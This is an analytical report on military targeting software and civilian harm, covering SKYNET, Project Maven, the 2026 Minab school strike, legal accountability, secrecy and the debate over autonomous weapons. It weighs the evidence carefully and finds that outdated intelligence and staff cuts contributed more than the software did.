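In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that found Lavender violates international humanitarian law. The IDF say both tools are lawful because people assess each target and each strike. International law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage expected from that attack. A fixed limit of 15 or 20 civilians for every junior militant, whatever his importance, would replace that case-by-case judgement. The IDF's procedures forbid approving strikes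 by category, so if Abraham's sources are right, the officers broke Israel's published rules as well.

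## Targeting software in American strikes, from Pakistan to the Minab school

In 2008 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) began "signature strikes" in Pakistan, attacking people because of how they behaved, often without knowing their names. American agencies have since used software to score phone records, find vehicles in drone video and prepare long lists of targets. On 28 February 2026 the United States fired at a site on one of those lists, a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. More than 150 people died, most of them children.

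### Strikes on patterns of behaviour

In what officials call a personality strike, the CIA knows whom it wants to kill. In a signature strike, officers watch a place by drone, sometimes for days, and look for behaviour they associate with militants, such as armed men training in a compound. If they see enough of it, they may attack without identifying anyone.

Many civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas carried guns and met in groups, as militants did. On 17 March 2011 a CIA drone strike killed about 40 people at a gathering in Datta Khel. American officials said the dead were militants, but survivors and Pakistani officials said tribal elders had met there to settle a dispute over a mine. In January 2015 the CIA attacked an al-Qaeda compound after hundreds of hours of surveillance and killed two hostages it had not known were inside, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo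 Porto.

No public evidence shows that software chose either target. But a signature is a rule about behaviour, and a computer can apply such a rule to millions of people at once.

### SKYNET's seven couriers

In 2015 The Intercept published leaked slides about SKYNET, a US National Security Agency (NSA) program. The NSA used SKYNET to look for al-Qaeda couriers in the phone records of about 55 million people in Pakistan. The records showed who called whom, when and from where, but not what they said.

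The program summarised each phone's use in about 80 features, including trips at night and frequent changes of SIM card or handset. It then scored the phone with a random forest, a trained classifier made of many decision trees. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions about the features, and the score is higher when more trees end at "courier".

The NSA had only seven known couriers as examples. According to a 2016 analysis in Ars Technica, developers trained the program on six of them and tested whether it could find the seventh among 100,000 randomly chosen phone users. The slides give a false-positive rate of 0.18 per cent at a threshold that missed half the couriers. A version that also used existing intelligence reports lowered the rate to 0.008 per cent.

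The table applies both rates to 55 million people and supposes, for illustration, that 1,000 of them were couriers.

| False-positive rate | Innocent people flagged | Couriers flagged | Couriers as a share of everyone flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 99,000 | 500 | 0.5% |
| 0.008% | 4,400 | 500 | 10% |

Most alerts are false because what the system is meant to detect is so rare, as with the Soviet satellite alarm of 1983. Some articles say the lower rate would flag 15,000 people, but they apply it to Pakistan's whole population.

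The test was also too small to support such precise rates. A rate of 0.008 per cent among 100,000 people is only eight people, which is compatible with a true rate that would flag anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700 people among 55 million. The estimate of missed couriers is much weaker because it rests on seven examples. Missing about half of them is compatible with a program that finds anywhere from 15 to 85 per cent of couriers. The seven may also have shared habits that couriers in other networks lacked.

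Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, received one of the highest scores. His job required him to travel to militant areas and talk to militants, so his phone records resembled a courier's. The slides labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied.

Ars Technica's headline suggested that SKYNET might be killing thousands of innocent people, but nobody has publicly traced a strike to it. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014, "We kill people based on metadata." His remark is good evidence that phone records contributed to strikes, but he did not mention SKYNET. The NSA also had a reason to leave couriers alive, because they could lead it to someone more important, as one had led the CIA to Osama bin Laden.

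### From drone video to a list of targets

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The project's object-detection software uses a learned classifier to draw a box around each object in the video and assign it a category, such as "vehicle" or "person". The software can detect a lorry on a road, but a person must still judge whether the people in it are fighters.

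Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after protests, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept. Besides detecting objects, Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intelligence reports on one map, which outlines potential targets in yellow and schools, hospitals and other protected places in blue. Officers use the system to assemble and check lists of proposed targets. Like Israel's systems in Gaza, it is a decision-support system.

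Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Air Force Times. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* lists snow, dense foliage and decoys among its hindrances. A single accuracy figure combines two kinds of error, missing a tank and mistaking a farm lorry for one, and the second is more dangerous to civilians.

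The military first publicly linked particular strikes to Maven in February 2024, after American aircraft bombed targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said computer vision had helped find the targets. Local reports said up to three civilians died, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, according to Airwars. Moore's statement does not show that Maven misidentified anything.

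### A vehicle at Barisha, 2019

Maven had contributed to at least one attack years earlier. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026) revealed that the software detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed while most of their cameras were on the compound. The ground commander then called in an attack.

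Shabibi identifies the vehicle's occupants as three farm workers on their way home from an olive press. Fire from the helicopters killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and the third man, Barakat, lost his right arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim that the victims were civilians who had done nothing threatening, and never released the results of a second review.

If this was the vehicle Maven detected, the software was correct that a vehicle was there. The commander made the fatal judgement that it was a threat, but might not have known about it without the software. Better detection can therefore increase the number of mistaken attacks if people do not also get better at telling who is in a vehicle.

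### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven reached the American special forces at Baledogle air base in Somalia in December 2017. Its developers had trained the first models on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars.

Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before and the two years after Maven arrived. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), alleged American strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79.

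Most of that increase came from the greater number of strikes. At the earlier average, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher average per strike. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians also rose, from about one in seven (roughly 9 of 64) to more than one in five (at least 31 of 153). With so few strikes, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

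In March 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, commanders needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened this standard and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. The military also relied more on private contractors.

The increase in strikes began before Maven could have caused it. The United States announced 31 strikes in Somalia in 2017, more than in any earlier year, and 45 in 2018 by mid-December, according to The Cipher Brief. Maven was in the country for at most the last month of 2017. It may have contributed to the increase after that, since its purpose was to find more targets faster, and looser rules would have allowed commanders to attack more of them.

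A better comparison would start in April 2017. The looser rules were already in force during the eight months before Maven arrived in December, so a sharp rise in civilian deaths per strike after that would be harder to attribute to the rules. Comparing strikes that used Maven with strikes from the same months that did not would be better still, but the Pentagon has not disclosed which strikes used it. The Intercept called it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

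Even when a strike is well documented, it can be hard to tell whether targeting software contributed to a mistake. On 1 April 2018, four months after Maven arrived, a strike near El Buur killed a woman and a child. The Intercept (2019) reported that the American command for Africa first said it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians, then admitted the two deaths a year later. A later investigation, republished by the Pulitzer Center (2023), found that the Americans had mistaken the woman and child for one adult man. Either a classifier or a person watching blurred video could make that mistake, and no published evidence shows that Maven had a part in it.

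The Airwars figures indicate that strikes did not become visibly safer after Maven arrived, contrary to what its advocates promise. This is a narrower conclusion than The Intercept's headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, might suggest. Palantir told the reporters that its technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but the public record from Somalia shows no sign of this.

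### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Between 170 and 264 pupils were there. Just Security writes that three missiles hit the site in rapid succession, but Bloomberg counted two.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, next to a naval base. By about 2017, it had been walled off from the base and had separate entrances. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

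A Tomahawk flies to coordinates that planners have loaded into it, so it can hit the chosen building precisely even if they have chosen the wrong one. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images and videos that a precision strike had severely damaged the school at about the same time as attacks on the naval base. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, a UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile meant for the base.

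Nobody has published a final list of the dead. Iranian authorities gave a total of 168. On 3 March the judiciary's news agency said that at least 110 children had died, but its breakdown of 66 boys and 54 girls adds up to 120. Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) records both this announcement and a collage of 119 dead children that the authorities published four days later. The number of children killed is therefore probably closer to 120 than to 110. The breakdown suggests that the many accounts describing a girls' school are incomplete.

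The UN mission counted at least 156 dead, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). Just Security reports at least 165 deaths, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reports about 180. Bloomberg's later investigation reports more than 150, including at least 123 children. An internet blackout in Iran made the toll hard to check independently, but by all of these estimates, most of the victims were children.

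### From an old entry to a missile

President Trump at first suggested Iran was to blame. On 11 March, American newspapers reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States at fault and that planners might have used outdated data. Israel denied any part in the strike, and two Israeli officials said the Americans had not checked this target with them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

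The fullest account of the causes comes from Bloomberg, which in September cited officials with direct knowledge of the Pentagon's still-unpublished inquiry. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's report in Russian. In its account, military intelligence had classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility for years, and nobody updated the entry. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed, but recorded this in a system that was not connected to the main database. Planners later drew their targets from the main database, which still listed the building as military.

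The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees that database and its long-delayed replacement. When reporters asked about the flaws, the agency did not address them directly and pointed to the thorough work of its analysts, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

Bloomberg's sources also said the Pentagon had cut its teams for preventing civilian harm, which might have caught the error, by about 90 per cent. They said Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one, and that nobody from it reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

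The UN mission examined the result of the attack but not the Pentagon's databases. It found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and at a sports complex in Lamerd, where a strike killed 22 people the same day. The finding that the missile was aimed at the school does not contradict Bloomberg's account, because planners who thought the building was military would also have aimed at it. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, and Central Command denied responsibility for Lamerd.

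### What is known about Maven and Claude

According to Hudson, Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. It therefore probably handled the Minab target in some form, but that does not mean it chose the school. In his *Letter to SecDef on Minab strikes* (2026), Senator Tim Kaine describes lists of targets selected before the war and an outdated assessment from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The low accuracy figures in coverage of the strike measure object recognition in images, which is a different task from checking whether an old record is still accurate.

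According to Bloomberg's sources, some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence automatically. It did not flag the school. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

In July, CNN had given a different account, based on three sources. They said that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, although the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about it (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)). If someone dismissed an alert for this target, the software had worked, but if the platform displayed none, staff had relied on a check that did not exist. Both accounts could be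 true if the platform warned that a record was old but Maven could not detect that the building had changed.

The role of Claude, the language model made by Anthropic, is even less clear. The New York Times reported in March that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Less than two weeks after the strike, officials told the newspaper that human error, not new technology, was the likely cause. Later findings give software a larger role, but they concern Maven, and nothing published shows that Claude processed the record of the school.

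The headline of Erfan's (2026) newsletter, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, is therefore an overstatement. The newsletter itself lists reliance on AI as one of three failures, after outdated intelligence and staff cuts.

### Data, staff, speed and software

The outdated database entry is the best-supported cause of the strike, and probably the only one without which it would not have happened. If the database had described the building as a school, planners would have had no reason to aim at it. The error had been there for about nine years, so haste in February 2026 cannot explain it. Maven cannot explain the error either, because a paper list copied from the same database would have contained the same mistake.

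The other causes reduced the chance that anyone would notice. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's report, Maven condensed hours of work on target lists into minutes. If checking one site against recent satellite images took half an hour, ten people could check 1,000 sites in 50 hours each, while one person would need 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks.

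This makes the staff cuts look serious. A full team might not have checked every site, but if it had checked Minab, it would have had a good chance of spotting the mistake, because a football pitch and painted walls are visible in the right image. The staff cuts and the speed of the campaign also made each other worse, because a larger team could have kept up with the pace, and the one remaining official would have had more time in a slower campaign.

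Reliance on software did harm mainly by discouraging that kind of check. Staff who expected Maven to catch outdated records could have taken the lack of a warning as evidence that the records were sound, much as the *Gettysburg*'s operators misinterpreted the lack of a signal from their faulty IFF. This would be a form of automation bias, although the staff would have been trusting a function they only assumed the software had. The sources do not establish how many people believed this or whether any of them worked on the Minab target.

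Lawfare argues that a human in the loop does not solve the problem, because people tend to defer to machines. It cites the *Vincennes* and says the ship's Aegis system mislabelled an airliner as a fighter, but a crew member added the F-14 label. People also supplied the wrong label at Minab, and the software passed it on.

An automatic comparison with a public map might have caught the error by flagging the school for someone to examine, as some targeting experts told reporters. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies that people have missed. The change shows that such a check was feasible, but it does not show that the Pentagon had asked for one before the war or that Palantir had promised one.

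The Pentagon could settle much of the remaining dispute with the platform's log for this target. The log should show when someone last verified the record, whether an alert appeared and who dismissed it.

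## Investigation, secrecy, punishment and compensation

The US military has investigated the Minab strike but does not appear to have published its findings. By July 2026 investigators had done most of the work, and Central Command, which had ordered the inquiry, was reviewing it, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. In October, DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the defence secretary's advisers had ruled out publication before the elections of 3 November. By contrast, the Pentagon took responsibility for a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, and described the operation, in less than a month.

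### Who investigates and for what purpose

Central Command is investigating a strike by its own forces, as it did after Flight 655 was shot down. Investigators inside the chain of command can order people to testify and obtain data that outsiders never see. Their job is usually to decide whether anyone broke the rules, so they concentrate on the people closest to the decision and seldom on the officers who ordered the investigation.

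Under international rules, civil air-accident investigators aim to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. The Dutch Safety Board therefore identified the missile that hit MH17 and criticised Ukraine for leaving its airspace open, but left the question of who fired it to prosecutors. Under the same rules, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation. Iran therefore led the investigation into its own attack on PS752, and Kazakhstan led the one into the crash of Flight 8243. If Flight 8243 had crashed near Grozny, Russia would probably have led that investigation.

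GAO and the Defense Science Board studied Patriot to improve the system, and explained its faults without naming a programmer or operator. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person is guilty. The UN mission that examined Minab needed only "reasonable grounds" and could conclude that a state had broken the law without identifying an officer.

### American suits over Flight 655

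In *Nejad v. United States* (1989), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, the families of four passengers sued the US government and 12 contractors that had built Aegis. The judge reasoned that the Constitution leaves military decisions to the president, and that courts have no standard for judging reasonable care in combat.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the same result for different reasons in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). It held that judges could hear such a claim, because the relatives wanted only money and no court would have to direct a military operation. But people can sue the US government only where Congress has allowed it, and Congress had excluded claims arising from "combatant activities" in time of war. The court counted the fighting in the Gulf as war, although Congress had never declared one. On its reading, the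 government would have been immune even if the crew had deliberately shot down a civilian aircraft.

The judges gave three reasons for this immunity. Congress did not want fear of lawsuits to make soldiers cautious in battle. War harms so many innocent people that it would make little sense to compensate only those harmed by negligence. And few Americans would want to punish service members for acts meant to save their own lives.

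The companies had no immunity of their own, but the court held that they owed no duty of care to people against whom the Navy used force. That would protect them even if they had designed Aegis badly. The airliner's transponder was working, and its pilots could not have heard most of the ship's warnings, but the court wrote that the plane "failed to communicate its civilian status". The case never reached a trial at which the relatives could have contested that statement.

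Other courts have disagreed about how far the combat exception protects companies, according to *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors*, a Congressional Research Service report. The Supreme Court gave contractors a further defence in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). Under that ruling, a manufacturer is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned of any dangers it knew about and the government did not.

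### State secrets and the makers of Patriot and Phalanx

Since 1950 the Supreme Court has barred American service members and their families from suing the government over injuries suffered in service. Some have sued the manufacturers instead. In the Second Circuit case *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics Corporation* (1991), the estate of one of the 37 sailors killed on the *Stark* accused the makers of the ship's defences, including the Phalanx gun, of negligence. To decide the case, a court would have needed to know what the weapons were supposed to do, whether the crew had tried to use them and why they had not stopped the missiles. The Navy secretary declared all of that secret, and the judges dismissed the suit. They also declined to examine the material in private, because anything relevant would be secret.

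Akiko White, the widow of the F/A-18 pilot killed by a Patriot missile in 2003, sued Patriot's manufacturer in the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts. In *White v. Raytheon Company* (2008), the judge accepted that she could make an initial case from public information. But the Army secretary had declared Patriot's identification software and the battery's orders secret. The judge saw no way for Raytheon to defend itself without them, so he dismissed the suit "for reasons of state".

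The suit still made new information public. Raytheon blamed the Army, citing an August 2003 letter from a Navy commander. According to Raytheon's summary, a radar aircraft had correctly tracked White's jet as friendly, but the military had not connected Patriot to the radar aircraft. The company also wrote that White might not have switched on his transponder. Raytheon chose these points to shift the blame, and no court tested them.

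No court appears to have held a weapon's manufacturer or programmer liable for any of the incidents in this report. In the nearest case, an Ontario court in 2024 held Ukraine International Airlines liable to the families of PS752's passengers, because the airline could not show that it had properly assessed the risk of flying out of Tehran on the morning of the flight.

### International courts and criminal trials

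Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice in 1989. Its case was partly an appeal against a decision by ICAO's council, which had deplored the shootdown without condemning the United States. In a pleading, the United States argued that it had investigated the incident and tried to compensate the families, while Iran had immediately sought political condemnation. The two governments settled in 1996, so the court never ruled on the case.

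The Justice Department nevertheless admitted in its briefs to the international court that the *Vincennes* had been in Iranian waters, as the Ninth Circuit noted.

In November 2022 a Dutch court sentenced two Russians and a Ukrainian in their absence to life imprisonment for their part in the downing of flight MH17, and acquitted a third Russian. None of the three convicted men had fired the missile, but the judges found that they had helped to obtain and deploy the launcher. The judges also ruled that it was no defence that the missile was probably fired in the belief that the target was a military aircraft. Soldiers of a state may lawfully attack enemy aircraft, but the separatists were not part of any state's forces. Russia denied controlling them, which weakened the best defence available to the men.

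In May 2025, ICAO's council found that Russia had broken its duty not to use weapons against civil aircraft in the downing of flight MH17. In July, the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the 298 deaths and for failing to investigate them. Eurojust, the European Union's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, has since published a study for lawyers of the court's judgment.

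Like Iran before it, Russia has appealed the council's decision to the International Court of Justice. ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026), a Russian news agency's account of a foreign ministry briefing, describes nine grounds of appeal and says that the decision is frozen. ICAO's founding treaty suspends most council decisions during an appeal, so the freeze does not mean that the judges doubt this one.

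The PS752 case shows how the legal basis for a lawsuit can affect a court's findings. Canadian law normally gives foreign states immunity but makes an exception for terrorism by certain states, including Iran. The Ontario judge who heard the families' first suit could award damages only if the attack was terrorism, and therefore intentional. Iran did not take part, so nobody argued that the attack was unintentional. The judge ruled for the families in 2021 and later awarded C$107 million for six victims. Canada's forensic team, which was not bound by that legal test, found no evidence of premeditation.

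An Iranian military court treated the shootdown as a crime by individuals. In 2023 it sentenced the missile unit's commander to 13 years in prison and nine others to between one and three years. The victims' families called the trial a sham that spared senior officials. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain have sued Iran at the International Court of Justice, and Iran has sued Canada there for allowing claims against it.

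President Putin at first apologised only for the fact that the Flight 8243 incident had happened in Russian airspace. President Aliyev demanded an admission of guilt, punishment and compensation. In October 2025 Putin acknowledged the role of Russian missiles, promised compensation and said that the authorities would assess the actions of the officials involved.

### Payment without an admission

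A government that wants to compensate people without accepting liability can pay *ex gratia*, as a favour rather than a legal debt. The United States announced such payments for Flight 655. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California recorded that the government still maintained it had acted in lawful self-defence and that Iran was ultimately responsible. Families can receive *ex gratia* payments without proving fault, but the payments don't require anyone to establish what went wrong.

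Under a 1996 settlement, the United States paid $61.8 million for the 248 Iranian victims, $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each other victim. Those figures imply 164 wage earners and 84 others. The US government expressed deep regret but did not admit liability.

The table compares some payments and offers, without adjusting for inflation.

| Deaths | Who paid or offered | Amount per person |
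|---|---|---|
| USS *Stark*, 1987 | Iraq | About $740,000 |
| Flight 655, 1988 | United States | $300,000 or $150,000 |
| Siberia Airlines 1812, 2001 | Ukraine | $200,000 |
| Giovanni Lo Porto, 2015 | United States | About $1.3 million |
| PS752, 2020 | Iran (offer) | $150,000 |

A stray Ukrainian missile fired during an exercise hit the Siberia Airlines flight, which crashed into the Black Sea, killing 78 people. Lo Porto was an Italian hostage killed in a CIA drone strike. The differences in compensation probably owe more to diplomacy than to each family's loss. The United States paid the most to the family of an allied country's citizen, and Iraq was seeking American goodwill when it paid compensation for its attack on the *Stark*.

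An admission does not guarantee compensation. US Africa Command admitted in 2019 that its strike near El Buur in Somalia had killed a woman and a child, but their relatives had received nothing when The Intercept spoke to them four years later.

### Discipline and medals

Nobody was punished for shooting down Flight 655. General Crist wanted to censure the *Vincennes*'s air-warfare adviser, but Defense Secretary Carlucci overruled him on Admiral Crowe's advice. The Navy later gave the adviser a commendation medal and Captain Rogers the Legion of Merit. Many Iranians see the medals as a reward for the attack. Rogers's award was for his two years in command, and captains often receive such an award when they leave a ship. But the Navy could have foreseen how it would look.

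The Patriot crews also escaped punishment, including the tactical director whom an Army board had wanted to reprimand. Captain Hodges of the *Gettysburg* lost his command, although nobody had died. U.S. Fleet Forces Command mentions only "appropriate accountability actions" for all four accidents of that deployment, except that it records the removal of the *Truman*'s captain after the carrier hit a merchant ship. The Navy can remove a captain because his superiors have lost confidence in him, without proving an offence. This makes removal much easier than a trial and partly explains the contrast with Rogers, whose superiors still had confidence in him.

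The United States has rarely prosecuted anyone over these incidents. After two American F-15s shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters in 1994, the Air Force tried one officer from a radar aircraft's crew, and a military jury acquitted him. The Soviet Union reprimanded Stanislav Petrov, who had correctly judged a missile warning to be false, for failing to keep his logbook.

### The accountability gap

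Some critics of autonomous weapons argue that nobody could fairly be held responsible for the deaths these weapons cause. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that if a weapon makes its own choices, its programmers could not have predicted them all, and the commander who sent it did not make them. Nor can the machine be punished in any meaningful sense. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong, because a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death. Human Rights Watch added a legal version of the argument in *Mind the Gap* (2015). Criminal law usually requires intent or recklessness, which would be hard to prove against a commander whose weapon did something unexpected, and immunities block most civil suits.

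Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force general and lawyer, argued in 2016 that existing law is sufficient. A commander who uses a weapon without understanding how it will behave can already be guilty of dereliction of duty or worse, and a state remains responsible for what its forces do. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof accepts that there is a gap in the law but would fill it by making states pay for unlawful harm, whether or not any individual committed a crime.

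The incidents so far support the legal half of the argument better than the philosophical half. Investigators knew who gave the order on the *Vincennes* and who made the launcher ready near Karbala. The families' suits failed because of immunity and secrecy, which would protect a state just as well if a person had aimed every weapon. In the MH17 case, by contrast, judges convicted people for supplying and deploying a weapon even though the court did not know who had fired it. A court could treat the commander of an autonomous weapon similarly, though a soldier in a regular army could still plead an honest mistake.

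Sparrow could answer that he was writing about who deserves blame, not who receives it. Rogers made a decision, so people can argue about whether he was at fault. If a program had made it, there might be no one to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish has described a different danger, in which the nearest person becomes a "moral crumple zone" and is blamed for a system he barely controls. The Army board's proposed reprimand may be an example, since the tactical director had seconds to act on a false track that his own equipment had created.

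### The case for secrecy

The Navy secretary, Lawrence Garrett, explained the military's reasons for secrecy in a declaration attached to the Second Circuit's ruling on the *Stark*. An enemy who knew a weapon's weaknesses could exploit them or build countermeasures, and one who knew the rules of engagement could work out how close to come without drawing fire. The Navy had 51 frigates of the *Stark*'s class and expected to use them well into the twenty-first century, so details of an old accident could still be useful to an enemy. In White's case, the government added that an expert can learn sensitive information by combining details that are harmless on their own.

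These reasons are serious, but they are weaker for some kinds of information. An enemy who knew how many people reviewed the Minab target list would learn little about how to defeat a missile. Secrecy can also hide a fault from the soldiers who need to know about it. The Patriot units in Kuwait had never heard about the false tracks that a battery in Jordan had already seen.

The history of the state secrets privilege is another reason for caution. The Supreme Court established the privilege's modern form in 1953, in a case brought by widows of civilian engineers killed in a B-29 bomber crash. The widows had asked for the accident report, but the Air Force said releasing it would endanger secret equipment. The report, made public decades later, contained almost nothing about that equipment but described poor maintenance. A federal appeals court refused to reopen the case, reasoning that details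 of the aircraft itself might have been sensitive at the time.

Delay can keep records from the public almost as effectively as refusal. The Black Vault, a website that publishes government records, asked several agencies for files on the false alarm of 3 June 1980. Most denied having any. The National Archives took nearly two years to send 24 pages and another year to send 14 more.

The Pentagon has not given a detailed public reason in the Minab case. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told reporters in the summer that it would release the report "when the appropriate time is right", and President Trump still said, "I don't think it was us." *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported pressure from Congress in July. Meanwhile, researchers at Airwars had identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, from public sources,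 but could not establish why the school was on the list.

### How the gaps distort the record

American cases dominate the public record, partly because the United States fights often and uses a lot of automation, and partly because its incidents are exposed by congressional auditors, freedom-of-information requests, lawsuits and former officials who talk to reporters. Outsiders know about the Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983 mainly from memoirs and interviews, and comparable Chinese incidents could have left no public trace. The long list of American false alarms is therefore poor evidence that American systems were less reliable.

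Destroyed airliners are much harder to hide, because they leave wreckage and bereaved families, often in several countries. Missiles destroyed three airliners between 2014 and 2024. Russian-backed separatists or their Russian suppliers fired on the first, Iran on the second and Russia on the third. Three cases are too few to rank countries, but the United States does not predominate among these incidents, which are the hardest to conceal.

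Suppose two countries each have 102 incidents, of which 100 are near-misses and two, or about 2 per cent, are disasters. Neither can hide a disaster, but one eventually publishes 40 of its near-misses and the other only two. The first country then appears to have had 42 incidents, about 5 per cent of which ended in disaster, while the second appears to have had four, half of which did.

An accident rate also requires a count of the times nothing went wrong. The fratricide rate for American Patriots in 2003 can be calculated only because the Army disclosed every engagement. For most weapons, outsiders have no such count. Garrett's declaration lists a naval radar's false-alarm rate and the average time between its failures among the facts the Navy keeps secret. Outsiders cannot calculate Phalanx's error rate per hour in automatic mode, or how often Maven's suggestions lead to a mistaken strike.

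Secrecy probably also shifts blame from equipment to people. The same declaration classifies test results that reveal uncorrected deficiencies in the ship's electronic-warfare system, but the Navy can publish a sailor's failure to speak up because it gives an enemy nothing to exploit. The official summary of the *Gettysburg* inquiry, which lists only human and organisational causes, fits this pattern. Secrecy can also hide human fault, because rules of engagement are secret too, and they might show that a crew had ignored an order or that the order itself was reckless.

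Comparisons over time are unreliable for a similar reason. Researchers have had decades to obtain the documents on the alarms of 1979 and 1980, but the files on Gaza and Minab are still closed. Recent software may look more mysterious than the old warning computers partly because nobody has yet released its logs.

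## How the incidents are used in the debate over autonomous weapons

People debating autonomous weapons repeatedly cite four incidents: the Soviet alarm of 1983, the loss of Flight 655, the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the reported attack in Libya. The lessons are less clear than they seem because both people and machines affected the result in most of these incidents.

### Petrov and the human decision

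The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, gave Stanislav Petrov a posthumous award in 2018. His story is the usual example given for leaving the final decision to a person. The satellites' computer could apply only the rules its designers had written, and they had not foreseen that sunlight could look like missile exhaust, whereas Petrov could also consider why the United States would start a war with only five missiles.

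But one correct judgement is weak evidence of how people usually perform. If officers in his position were wrong half the time, one success would still be unsurprising. Every known alarm of this kind has also been false, so the record shows only whether people can dismiss false warnings. A program that dismissed every warning would have been right each time, but it would also miss a real attack.

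A better argument for human review is that even an imperfect check can stop most false alarms. If a computer raises a false alarm on one night in 1,000, and an officer believes one false alarm in ten, a mistaken report goes forward on only one night in 10,000. Since nobody can undo a nuclear launch, that check is worth some delay, but it doesn't help if the officer believes every alarm.

### The *Vincennes* and the case for more automation

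The roboticist Ronald Arkin cited Flight 655 in support of autonomous weapons. The ship's crew had reported that the airliner was diving, while Aegis recorded it climbing. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin argued that a machine could avoid scenario fulfilment, in which people interpret information to fit what they expect. He also argued that a machine could hold its fire when uncertain because it need not protect itself. At the UN talks in 2018, the United States made a related argument that automation in weapons could reduce harm to civilians.

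However, the crew got their information through the same machine, which had reused a track number without alerting them. Accurate altitude data alone would not have saved the airliner. A fully automatic ship would have needed a rule for unidentified aircraft that approached and ignored warnings. If the rule had been to fire at 20 miles, the passengers would have died sooner. A rule that spared climbing aircraft would have saved them, but it would not have helped the British Tornado in 2003, which was descending to land.

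The Vincennes case is better evidence for software that can warn the crew against firing but has no control over the weapons. A prominent alert that the aircraft was climbing would have used Aegis's accurate tracking and left the decision to Captain Rogers.

### Patriot and the limits of supervision

Critics conclude from the Patriot launches of 2003 that a person on the loop is no safeguard when the weapon works faster than the person can think. A government can truthfully say that people supervised every Patriot launch that year, but the crew that shot down the Tornado had at most a minute to decide and almost nothing to check the screen against.

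Defenders of automation reply that an army can change its training, its classification criteria and its firing modes. Such changes had mixed results during the 2003 war. After the Tornado's loss, the order to keep launchers on standby did not prevent a second shootdown. The Air Force's later ban on firing without permission protected aircraft but risked letting ballistic missiles through.

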